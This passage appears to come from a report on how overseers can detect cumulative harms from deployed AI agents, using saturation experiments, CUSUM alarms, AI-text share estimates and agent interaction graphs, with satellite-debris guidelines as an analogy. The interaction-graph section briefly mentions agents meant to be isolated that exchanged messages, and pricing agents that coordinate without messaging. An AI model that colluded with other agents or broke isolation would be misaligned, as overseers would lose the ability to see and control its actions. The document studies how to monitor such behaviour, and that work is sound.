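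Knowing each office's average wait from before the agents arrived reduces that number a lot, because the overseer can use this baseline to adjust for offices that are always slower than others. If the baseline has a correlation of 0.9 with the office's later average, the adjustment removes 81 percent of the variation between offices, and about 300 offices per group are enough. Once the agents have arrived, the overseer can get this baseline only if the offices kept the records.

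The measurement method must also stay the same. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked the variety of vocabulary in a group of agents. Its measure depended strongly on the amount of text in each observation, which was constant in April but varied in May. A change between the two months could therefore have come from the amount of text alone, so the researchers recalculated the measure using equal amounts.

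### Why a test of users can miss the harm

Companies usually test a product by giving it to a random half of a group of people and comparing the two halves. For a cumulative harm, this can give the wrong answer however many people take part. Let Y be the number of days sooner an applicant gets a decision, and suppose

Y = a + βT + γp

Here T is 1 for people who use an agent and 0 for everyone else, and p is the saturation, the share of all applicants who use one. β is the effect on the user, and γ is the effect on everyone of raising p from 0 to 1. Suppose β = +1, because an agent fills in the form correctly, and γ = −3, because agents file so many extra appeals that the queue gets longer. The table shows the change in days relative to an office with no agents.

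| Share using an agent | Users | Non-users | Average | What the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.97 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | +1 |
| 100% | −2 | none left | −2 | no comparison possible |

Users and non-users wait in the same queue, so γp is the same for both and cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. The test therefore measures only β, a gain of one day. Full deployment brings β + γ = −2, a loss of two days for everyone. Adding more people to the test only makes the estimate of β more precise.

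Applicants also have a reason to keep adopting the agent until everyone uses it, because a user gets a decision one day sooner than a non-user, whatever share of applicants already use it. If surveyed, they might well say they're glad they adopted it.

The straight line in this model is a simplification. γ could look like zero in a small trial if the queue is below capacity, but be large later.

### Varying the share of users by area

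To measure γ, researchers have to vary p. In a two-stage design, they first randomly choose what share of people in each area to offer the product, then randomly choose which people. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design in France, where the government was paying private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find jobs. The worry was that graduates who got help would take jobs from those who didn't.

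The researchers put 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. In each group, one area offered help to none of its eligible job-seekers, and the others to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who were out of work at the start. About 43 percent of the unemployed people who were offered help took it.

After eight months, people offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who weren't. An ordinary test would have measured that difference as the benefit. But the people not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no programme. On these figures, their losses account for most of the apparent gain, and the offer raised a person's chance of a stable job by about 0.4 points relative to areas with no programme. The gains also faded with time. Crépon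 and colleagues conclude that the programme created a negligible number of jobs for its cost.

The evidence for those losses is weaker than for the gains. The 2.1 points are significant only at the 10 percent level, and a narrower measure, long fixed-term contracts, gave an insignificant 1.3 points. The theory predicts that losses grow with the share of people offered help, but they didn't clearly do so. The researchers suggest that they had too little data to see this. That is plausible, because with 47 areas at each level, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.58 standard deviations between areas, which is large. The losses were bigger where graduates competed mainly with each other and where jobs were scarce, which does fit the theory. The paper also cites a British study that found no significant harm to people outside a similar programme and a Danish one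 that found hints of substantial harm.

With only two levels, 0 and 100 percent, the researchers could have detected a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, but they would have had no untreated neighbours to study. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, show that, in general, the better a design is at measuring effects on other people, the worse it is at measuring the average effect.

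A developer could run the French experiment with an agent that files benefit appeals, using offices as the areas. It would need several things that developers don't usually arrange:

- **Control over who gets the agent.** The developer must be able to withhold it from whole areas, which is impossible once people can download the model.
- **A count of rival agents.** If applicants at a "0 percent" office use another company's product, the office is no longer a clean comparison.
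- **Results for everyone.** The developer's logs cover only its own users, so the office has to supply waiting times for the rest.
- **Separate queues.** If busy offices pass appeals to a national centre, the harm reaches the 0 percent areas too and the experiment understates it. In France, only 17 percent of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it, so the areas were fairly separate. An online marketplace has no such areas, though its owner might vary saturation by product category.
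- **Time and a stable version.** The trial has to outlast any delay in the effect, and an update halfway through would mix two agents' results.

The experiment needs more cases when take-up is low. If only a third of the people offered an agent use it, the effect of the offer is about a third as large, and detecting it takes nine times as many cases. The experiment would also deliberately expose some areas to a possible harm, although a general release would expose all of them.

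### Comparing early and late adopters

Often the agents are already spreading, and nobody assigned them at random. The overseer can still use differences in when places adopted them. For example, agents might have reached one group of offices in early 2025 and a second group a year later.

| | Average wait in 2024 | Average wait in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early offices | 30 days | 36 days | +6 |
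| Late offices | 28 days | 31 days | +3 |
| Difference | | | +3 |

The estimated effect of the agents is three days. Subtracting each office's earlier figure removes lasting differences between the groups, and subtracting the change in the late offices removes the effects of nationwide changes, such as a recession.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents. That assumption fails if offices turned to agents because their queues were already getting worse. The overseer can check whether the two groups moved together in 2022 and 2023. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but not proven. The study of German petrol prices faced the same difficulty.

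When the late offices adopt agents in 2026, the early offices can be a misleading comparison, even though their use of agents is no longer changing. If the agents are still causing waits there to grow, subtracting that growth will make the effect on the late offices look too small, and could even make it look like an improvement.

This method works only while adoption is uneven. Once every office has agents, no unaffected group remains, and the overseer has to rely on the baseline and on guesses about what would have happened without the agents.

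### A running alarm

Overseers also need a way to notice a change while it is happening. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses over the baseline until the total is too large to dismiss as chance. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it for factory inspection in 1954. Each week, the overseer updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + this week's count − μ − k)

Here μ is the baseline average. The allowance k is usually half of the smallest rise worth detecting, and it keeps ordinary variation from building up. The total S never goes below zero, so a run of good weeks can't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h.

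Suppose staff at a benefits office normally correct 100 appeals a week, with a standard deviation of 10. The overseer wants to catch a rise of 10, so she sets k = 5 and h = 40.

| Week | Corrections | Count − 105 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | −8 | 0 |
| 2 | 108 | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 101 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 112 | +7 | 7 |
| 5 | 106 | +1 | 8 |
| 6 | 117 | +12 | 20 |
| 7 | 109 | +4 | 24 |
| 8 | 103 | −2 | 22 |
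| 9 | 118 | +13 | 35 |
| 10 | 114 | +9 | 44 (alarm) |

No week reached 120, which is two standard deviations above normal, so a manager who reacted only to exceptional weeks would have done nothing. The alarm went off in the seventh week of the rise.

A lower threshold would have caught it sooner but would also give more false alarms. The figures below use a standard approximation for independent weekly counts that follow a bell curve.

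| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in catching a rise of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 119 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 40 | 338 weeks | 8.3 weeks |
| 50 | 938 weeks | 10.3 weeks |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 adds about four weeks of delay and makes false alarms eight times rarer, which seems worthwhile for one office. But an overseer running the chart for 100 offices at a threshold of 50 would still get a false alarm about every nine weeks. People may start to ignore the alarms, so somebody has to decide in advance how many the staff can investigate. The acceptable delay depends on the harm. Four extra weeks matter far more for wrongful payments that nobody can recover than for a queue that the office can clear later.

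The chart is slow to catch rises smaller than the one it was set for. With a threshold of 50, a rise of 2.5 corrections a week would take about 142 weeks on average to detect, or nearly three years. Pooling helps because the average wait over 10,000 independent appeals has a standard deviation of σ/100. The delay of 0.01σ that no applicant could notice therefore shifts the weekly average by one standard deviation, and a chart could catch it in about ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because holidays and changes in the law also move the average.

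Choosing a baseline is harder when the overseer is watching the agents themselves. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies charts of this kind to groups of agents and argues that a fixed baseline is useless because agents naturally drift as they interact. An overseer could instead keep updating the baseline with recent weeks, but that could hide a slow harm. A wait that grows by half a day each month would always look normal compared with the month before. It seems better to use a moving baseline for how agents behave and a fixed one, from before the agents arrived, for what happens to people.

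### Ratios of complaints

For some harms the only early evidence is complaints. Drug regulators have the same problem, since they get reports of side effects but often don't know how many people took the drug. They compare the mix of reports instead. In this invented example, a regulator has received 4,400 reports about AI agents that pay bills:

| | Duplicate payments | Other problems | Share that are duplicates |
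|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| All other agents | 100 | 3,900 | 2.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, so duplicate payments make up four times as large a share of the reports about agent X as of the reports about other agents. A well-known screening rule in drug safety requires a ratio of at least two, at least three cases, and a statistical test showing that chance is an unlikely explanation. A high ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the harm occurs.

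Most people never report a problem, but this distorts the ratio only when reporting is uneven. If one victim in fifty reports, whatever the product and the problem, the ratio stays at 4. A news story about agent X might prompt another 40 customers to report old duplicate payments, which would raise the ratio to 7.3 even if no new duplicate payments had occurred. If 400 customers complained about a price increase instead, the ratio would fall to 2.

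The ratio can miss cumulative harm because it compares one product with the others. If all the products run on the same model and make duplicate payments equally often, the ratio is 1, however many payments are wrong. The regulator could instead compare current reports with those from before the agents were introduced, or with reports about payments that people made themselves.

Voluntary reports also miss harms that people don't recognise. Claude's users, for instance, rated conversations with a potential for harm more favourably than average. A simple remedy for duplicate payments is to check a random sample of bank records, which finds duplicates whether or not anyone complained and gives a rate as well as a ratio.

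### Estimating how much text AI wrote

Once the overseer has established a change, the next task is *attribution*, which means showing that the deployed systems caused it and identifying which ones did. If appeals to the office have doubled, a natural first step is to find out how many of them AI wrote. Judging whether AI wrote a particular letter is unreliable and could be unfair to the sender. The share of AI text in a whole collection is easier to estimate, because errors about individual letters don't matter as long as the total is right.

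An analyst can estimate what share of letters AI wrote from how often one word appears, without identifying which ones it wrote. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 2 percent of letters that people write and 12 percent of letters that AI writes. If it now appears in 3 percent of all letters, AI wrote about (3 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 10 percent of them.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, did this with many adjectives at once in peer reviews of scientific papers. They measured how often each adjective appeared in older reviews written by people (distribution P) and in reviews that a language model wrote from the same instructions (distribution Q). New reviews should follow the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the share of AI text, and the estimate is the value of α that makes the observed text most likely. They checked the method on collections with a known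 share of AI text before applying it to new reviews.

At four AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared, between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text seemed to be substantially written or modified by AI. The share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant sign of AI use.

The estimate depends on both P and Q. Q depends on which model the researchers use and what they ask it to do, and real writers may use other models or give other instructions. Two studies that applied this method to the same computer-science abstracts got 35 percent and 18 percent. P varies because people in different countries and fields write differently. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, ran the method on papers from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The result was 4.4 percent AI text on average, and 17 percent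 in economics and management. When they built a separate P and Q for each combination of country and field, the average stayed about the same, but the spread between groups shrank by about two-thirds. An overseer who measured 5 percent in one region's appeals would need to know what the method gives for that region's old letters.

### Excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, used a method that doesn't need Q. They adapted it from studies that estimated Covid deaths by comparing total deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They projected how often each word should have appeared in biomedical abstracts in 2024 and looked for words that appeared far more often. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so AI had probably processed at least 4.5 percent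 of them. The excess was 11.1 points for a group of 222 rarer words and 11.0 points for a separate group of ten common words. They concluded that AI had processed at least 10 percent of abstracts, and the published version raised this to 13.5 percent.

This is only a minimum, because some AI-edited abstracts contain none of the words, and others would have contained them anyway. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for the second problem. In December 2025, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", 17 points more than the 33 percent expected from the earlier trend. AI could add the word only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so the minimum share of AI-edited abstracts is 17 ÷ 67, or about 25 percent. The general formula is (q − p)/(1 − p), where q is the observed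 share of abstracts containing the word and p is the expected share.

To turn the minimum into an estimate, they combined marker words until nearly every abstract contained at least one. If AI-edited abstracts nearly always contain one, the minimum is close to the true share. In simulated data, it was within 2 percentage points of it. For the real papers, the estimate reached 68 percent of abstracts and 89 percent of full papers by the end of 2025. In passages of equal length, AI use was about twice as common in the discussion sections as in the methods.

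The high figures are plausible, since over 70 percent of researchers in one publisher's mid-2025 survey used AI for help with writing. But the figures rest on assumptions. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that turning a minimum into an estimate requires an assumption about how AI-processed abstracts were produced. Even the minimum assumes that people would otherwise have kept to the old trend. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", entering spontaneous human speech, so some of the excess may come from people who have picked up the style. Others now avoid these words on purpose, which lowers the estimate. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are smaller than that of direct editing. Their projection is based on data from 2018 to 2022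 and becomes less reliable every year.

### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of AI text across the web by classifying single pages with software, then correcting the total for the software's errors. The correction works like the one-word example, with a flag from the detector in place of the word. If a detector flags 3 percent of human pages, 80 percent of AI pages and 21.5 percent of all pages, the true share is (21.5 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 24 percent. The researchers used pages from before 2022 to help estimate how often the real detectors flag human text. They estimated error rates separately for English and other languages, and used one of their two detectors only on pages with English because it caught just 15 percent of the AI text in a test in other languages.

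They applied this to 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Texts | Date | Estimated share with AI text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews at four AI conferences | 2023–24 | 6.5–16.9% of the text | Liang and colleagues |
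| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | at least 10% | Kobak and colleagues |
| Open-access biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Open-access biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Web pages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |

These figures don't measure quite the same thing. A paper in which AI polished one paragraph counts as much as one that AI wrote entirely. The average page also differs from the average page that people read. The share was 11.6 percent on the few hundred most central sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses. This uneven spread is useful to an overseer, who can compare early and late adopters. AI text had reached 29.5 percent of .com pages but only 5.8 percent of .gov pages, and its share of English-only pages was about twice its share of pages with no English.

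A benefits office could apply the excess-word method to the appeal letters it receives, using letters from 2018 to 2022 to set a separate baseline for each type of appeal. The result would include the many letters that people write with a chatbot and then send themselves, so it would not be a count of agents. It also wouldn't show that AI caused the extra appeals, since some applicants who used AI would have appealed without it.

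### Which systems caused it

Vocabulary rarely identifies the product, because many models favour similar words and people now use models from many companies. The date of a change is more useful. If corrections jumped on 14 March at every office where one company's agent switched to a new version, and nowhere else, the update is the likely cause. An operator can produce better evidence by pausing its agents in randomly chosen weeks. If the queue shortens in those weeks and lengthens in the others, the agents are part of the cause. Pauses can't reveal slow effects such as lost trust, because trust wouldn't return within a week.

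The question of which system caused a cumulative harm may not have a single answer. In the earlier example, three companies' agents each add 60 appeals a day to an office with room for 100, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. If any one company stopped, the other two would still add 120 appeals a day and the backlog would still grow, so each company can truthfully say that the office would have been overloaded without it. Removing any one company would slow the growth by 60 a day, but counting 60 for each company gives 180, more than twice the actual growth, so these figures don't settle how much each company is responsible for. The overseer needs a rule for dividing the 80, such as in proportion to load, and should choose it before anyone knows who will have to pay.

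### Mapping which agents interact

Queues and word counts give little warning of harm that arises when agents deal with each other. For that, an overseer needs an *interaction graph*, a map in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two that exchange messages, tasks or money. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) records such a map as a table of traffic between agents. Most of the table is empty, so software can store only the filled entries. A million agents have a trillion possible entries, but if each contacts 20 others, only 20 million are filled. The researchers tried the method on simulated agents that explored a virtual environment together, so we don't yet know how well it works on real deployments.

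The simplest way to use the map is to compare it with what the operator intended. The roughly 1,200 agents that METR investigated were supposed to be isolated, so their map should have had no lines, and a single message between two of them would have been reason to look into it. An overseer can also watch for one agent that many others start to depend on, or for a group whose members deal more and more with each other.

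Pricing agents can coordinate without sending each other messages, so a map of messages would miss them. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that whoever runs a shared marketplace also look for prices that move together and bids that reinforce each other. This will produce false alarms, since rivals also raise their prices together when a common supplier raises its own.

Marketplace owners can do this because every transaction passes through their systems, and they can require participants to share their agents' records. In their August 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues find that the infrastructure for interaction-graph monitoring does not exist on the open internet. Agents there deal with each other directly, without a platform between them, so nobody can see the whole graph or is responsible for monitoring it.

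The most likely substitute is for companies to pool their records voluntarily. Methods for this are at an early stage, and the coverage could be poor. If the participating companies run 30 percent of all agents, and agents deal with each other at random, only 9 percent of links between agents (0.3 × 0.3) will have records from both sides, while 51 percent will have a record from at least one. The overseer can confirm a link from one side's record only if that record reliably identifies the other agent, and many agents on the open internet have no verifiable identity. Pooling would also have the same weakness as voluntary complaints, because operators whose agents collude have the least reason to take part.

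## Relying on voluntary guidelines

An overseer without legal powers has to rely on voluntary action for almost everything, including getting companies to pool their records of agents. Satellite operators offer the longest test of how well this works. Space agencies agreed on debris guidelines in 2002, and the European Space Agency has published yearly compliance figures since 2017.

### From 25 years to five

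The guidelines came from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC), which ESA and the American, Japanese and Russian space agencies founded in 1993. Nine more agencies have joined since. ESA summarises the guidelines' main aims as releasing less debris in normal operations, preventing break-ups, avoiding collisions, and clearing dead satellites and rocket stages out of the busiest orbits. In low orbit, operators should clear them within 25 years of the end of a mission. The IADC revised the guidelines in 2025 and kept the 25-year limit, though it wants the time to be as short as practicable.

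In 2007 the members of the United Nations endorsed similar guidelines, which call for limiting how long dead objects stay in low orbit but do not specify a number of years. Neither set of guidelines is legally binding.

The FCC went further in 2022. It gave satellites that it licenses, and foreign ones that serve American customers, five years to leave low orbit after finishing their missions. This is a legal requirement, and it applies to satellites launched from late September 2024. (Under the FCC's new licensing rules, a company can get a licence before its disposal plan is final, but Perry and Goel (2026), in *Ground Control to Major Reform*, note that it can't launch until the agency approves the plan.)

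ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. It also required that a dead satellite have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting anything larger than 1 cm before it re-enters. The Zero Debris Charter, a voluntary pledge that governments and companies can sign, followed the same year. It aims for a space industry that leaves no new debris behind by 2030.

A binding limit followed the first voluntary one after twenty years, and it was a fifth as long. The voluntary guidelines were still useful in the meantime. ESA credits the 2002 guidelines with shaping national regulations and technical standards, so a regulator who wanted a rule could start from definitions that specialists in many countries had already accepted.

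### Who complies

Air drag pulls a satellite out of a very low orbit within a few years, whatever its operator does. ESA calls such satellites naturally compliant and also reports results without them, which is a better test of whether operators try to comply. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly results over roughly the last decade for objects whose operators had to act to comply.

| Objects that needed to be moved | Met the 25-year limit | Met a 5-year limit |
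|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 45–90% | 30–80% |

The trend is upward for both, though it has begun to level off for rocket stages. De Selding reports in *Owners of many LEO satellites that were retired in 2020* that 40 percent of the satellites that needed a manoeuvre that year did not attempt one. He adds that the growing number of satellites cancels out the improvement in percentages. If the share that did nothing fell from 40 percent of 100 satellites to 20 percent of 300, the number left behind would rise from 40 to 60.

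Compliance is better in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites keep pace with the turning Earth. There is no air to bring them down, so operators are supposed to push retiring satellites at least 235 km higher. Operators tried to do this with 85 to 100 percent of the satellites that retired during the last decade, and succeeded with 70 to 90 percent. One plausible reason for the better compliance is that operators usually want to put their next satellite in the same narrow belt.

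Mass also makes a large difference in low orbit. These figures are for satellites that have retired since 2020, including the naturally compliant ones.

| Mass of satellite | Leaves within 25 years | Leaves within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% |
| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 67% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | about 40% |

The heaviest satellites can leave the most debris if something hits them, and they have the lowest compliance rate. That rate hasn't improved, as it is about 57 percent for all those retired since 2000. An overseer who counted satellites while ignoring their mass would be too optimistic.

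### Did the guidelines cause the improvement?

ESA's figures can't be used to tell whether voluntary guidelines changed what operators do. Large fleets dominate the 100 to 1,000 kg class, and they mostly fly in low orbits where nearly 90 percent of satellites meet the 25-year limit without any action by their operators. Operators have other reasons to fly low, such as a shorter delay on internet connections.

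A change in the mix of satellites can raise average compliance even if no operator behaves better. If 57 percent of 100 heavy satellites comply, and 900 satellites from fleets with 92 percent compliance are added, overall compliance rises to 88.5 percent. Something like this has probably happened in orbit. In its forecasts, ESA assumes a successful disposal rate of 90 percent for constellations, unless it has better information, and 15 percent for other satellites.

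Readers of ESA's report also can't compare operators bound by national rules with those that answer only to the guidelines, because ESA deliberately leaves out ownership. The five-year rule is too recent to help, since it covers only satellites launched near the end of 2024 or later, and ESA's satellite figures stop at those that retired in 2024.

Observers on the ground can't always detect compliance. Spacecraft operators are supposed to empty fuel tanks and discharge batteries at the end of a mission so that nothing explodes later. ESA can't reliably tell these steps from an ordinary manoeuvre, so its disposal figures leave them out. This omission is serious because propulsion systems caused 43 percent of break-ups in the last ten years.

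ESA acknowledges that the rest is uncertain. It has to estimate when satellites without engines stopped working, and how long each dead satellite will stay in orbit depends on solar activity. It also revises earlier classifications from one edition to the next.

### A limit for each satellite and none for the total

Suppose every operator complied. If N satellites are working and each lasts L years, N/L of them retire every year. If each then takes T years to come down, the number of dead satellites in orbit settles at NT/L. The figures below assume a working life of five years and operators who use all the time allowed.

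| Working satellites | Dead satellites under a 25-year limit | Dead satellites under a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The shorter limit cuts the number of dead satellites in orbit by four-fifths, but a fivefold increase in the fleet would cancel that reduction. Operators can do much better than the limit. If satellites came down in six months, as some Starlinks do, a fleet of 10,000 would have only about 1,000 dead satellites in orbit at a time. But the guidelines don't limit fleet size, and a fleet of a million with the same disposal time would have 100,000.

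Disposal also fails sometimes. According to ESA's *SDM compliance evolution*, the agency requires at least a 90 percent chance of success, or 95 percent in low orbits from which a satellite would take more than 25 years to fall by itself. If a fleet of 10,000 satellites, each replaced every five years, flew so high that a failed satellite stayed up for 200 years, a 5 percent failure rate would strand 100 satellites a year, eventually leaving 20,000 failed satellites in orbit. A 1 percent failure rate would leave 4,000.

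ESA's collision test has the same limitation. Its 1 in 1,000 limit, which ESA describes as a cumulative probability, adds up the risk to one satellite over time, not across satellites. Ten thousand dead satellites that only just passed would have ten such collisions between them on average.

ESA's benchmark for the orbital environment as a whole does account for the total number of launches. ESA simulates 200 years in which 90 percent of objects meet the 25-year limit and launches continue at the rate of 2014, the last year before small satellites and large fleets changed the traffic. It uses the resulting risk as a first target for sustainability. If current behaviour continues, ESA expects the risk to be four times that level. These results don't separate the effect of extra launches from that of poor compliance. Still, the benchmark depends on a launch rate, and no guideline sets one.

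Restricting new fleets wouldn't solve the existing problem, though. ESA estimates that inactive objects account for 96 percent of today's risk in low orbit, including 65 percent from old rocket stages alone. It attributes 3 percent to constellations, assuming they dispose of 90 percent of their satellites.

Financial incentives can also work against restraint. The FCC had proposed a bond that operators would forfeit if they didn't build their fleets, with the amount rising for each satellite above 200. According to DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026), the agency instead adopted a flat $10 million bond for operators that join a yearly application round. That is $10,000 per satellite for a fleet of 1,000 and $1,000 for a fleet of 10,000. DLA Piper thinks the new structure may encourage larger constellations.

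### Less debris, more metal in the air

A satellite that leaves orbit on time burns up in the atmosphere. ESA described the growing number of re-entries in 2024 as a "positive trend" and a result of better compliance. These re-entries make orbit safer, but they also release metal into the atmosphere, and researchers are still trying to work out how it affects ozone.

Shortening the disposal limit changes the timing of re-entries more than their long-run number. If 1,000 satellites retire every year and each takes the full 25 years to come down, 1,000 re-enter every year. When the limit drops to five years, satellites that have already retired keep coming down at that rate, and newly retired ones start to join them five years later. Re-entries then double to 2,000 a year for 20 years before returning to 1,000. The extra 20,000 re-entries are the dead satellites that the new limit removes from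 orbit.

The increase is permanent for satellites that would otherwise have stayed up for centuries. Operators could once park some objects, mostly rocket stages, above 2,000 km, but this no longer meets current standards. Each object that an operator brings down instead of parking adds its metal to the atmosphere.

Designing satellites to burn up completely involves a similar trade-off. If 2,000 tonnes of satellites re-enter each year and 20 percent of their mass reaches the ground, 400 tonnes fall as fragments and 1,600 tonnes stay in the air. If 5 percent reaches the ground, only 100 tonnes fall, which is safer for people below, but the material left in the air rises by about 19 percent, to 1,900 tonnes.

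Operators could avoid part of this trade-off by steering objects into empty ocean, where surviving fragments endanger few people. They would then have less reason to make everything vaporise. Operators already steer some rocket stages this way, and the share of stages that re-enter under control has grown from 10 to over 65 percent in a decade. But controlled re-entry requires fuel and a working engine, and it leaves wreckage in the sea.

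The other measure is to make satellites last longer. If satellites worked for ten years instead of five, a fleet of the same size would need half as many replacements, which would halve both the re-entries and the number of dead satellites in orbit. But operators would have to keep using older technology, and an old satellite may be more likely to fail before it can dispose of itself. A reviewer who looked only at the disposal limit would not compare these options.

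### Why each operator waits for the others

Even a guideline that everyone wants may attract few followers. Suppose there are ten operators, and each one that adopts a safety measure pays 1 and gives every operator, including itself, a benefit of 0.5. If all ten adopt it, each pays 1 and gains 10 × 0.5 = 5, so each is 4 better off. But whatever the others do, an operator's own adoption costs it 1 and brings it only 0.5, so it is 0.5 better off not adopting.

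| Other operators that adopt | Net gain from adopting | Net gain from not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.5 |

In every row, an operator does better by 0.5 if it doesn't adopt, because it saves the whole cost and gives up only a tenth of the benefit its adoption would produce. If all ten reason this way, nobody adopts and each misses out on a gain of 4, even if none of them is careless or hostile. Economists call an operator that benefits from the others' efforts without contributing a *free rider*.

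Any operator that receives more than a fifth of the benefit gains by adopting the guidelines alone. With four equal operators, each would receive 1.25 units of benefit and would adopt them without encouragement. Voluntary adoption is therefore more likely when there are few operators or when one is very large.

When operators face the same choice repeatedly, being able to see each other's conduct helps them cooperate. The ten operators might agree to adopt the measure every year for as long as everyone else does. An operator that cheated would gain 0.5 in the first year and then lose 4 in every later year, once the others had noticed and stopped. The threat of that loss can deter cheating only if the others can detect it.

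An operator is only 0.5 short of breaking even, so a few extra contracts from customers who prefer responsible suppliers might also make up the difference.

The threat of a law can also work, if operators believe it. Suppose a regulator warns that unless all ten adopt the measure, it may impose a stricter rule that would cost each of them 6. If the other nine have adopted, the last operator saves 0.5 by holding out but risks losing 6, so it should adopt if it thinks the chance of the rule is above one in twelve. But if two or more operators are going to hold out, one more adoption won't prevent the rule, so the threat gives none of them a reason to adopt. The regulator may therefore also have to persuade operators that the rest will join.

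Starlink is evidence for part of this reasoning. SpaceX is lowering its satellites into less crowded orbits, and they dodge at a much lower collision risk than the industry standard. Nobody required it to do either. But because it has by far the largest fleet, it also gets the largest share of the benefit. If it received 60 percent of the 5 in the example, it would gain 3 at a cost of 1, and the smaller operators would share the other 2 without contributing.

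The same self-interest gives SpaceX little reason to reduce harm to outsiders. The brightness of its satellites is a better test, since astronomers get most of the benefit of dimmer ones. After complaints about the first Starlinks in 2019, SpaceX tried a dark coating and then fitted sunshades. It later dropped the sunshades because they blocked the lasers that connect newer satellites, and turned to other measures such as a mirror-like film that reflects sunlight away from the ground. Public pressure clearly had some effect, since dimming the satellites brought SpaceX no technical advantage. But SpaceX replaced a measure when it interfered with the network's performance, and astronomers had no power to insist on a particular brightness.

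Neither example affected the size of the fleet. SpaceX lowered its satellites' orbits and worked on making them dimmer while applying to launch up to a million more. Voluntarily limiting the number of satellites would cost an operator much more than coating them, because it would lose revenue from each satellite it gave up and perhaps create an opening for a rival.

### What AI companies have promised

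In July 2023, seven leading AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made the first set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists commitments to test systems before release, invest in security, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks.

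At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Such a threshold resembles a trigger, a measured value fixed in advance at which a stated restriction takes effect. But each company chooses its own thresholds for the risks from its own models or systems.

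The latest promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, or White House Accord, of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amazon and Microsoft, which made an earlier commitment in 2023, are not among the six companies. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an independent auditor to check whether the controls work, and a committee of directors to review the results.

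The Accord itself had no dates. The companies agreed to the dates below after a meeting with the administration in early December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
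| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

Dates make it easy to notice a broken promise, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But the auditors have no deadline, and a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. Because each company sets its own standards, six good audit reports could describe six different levels of safety.

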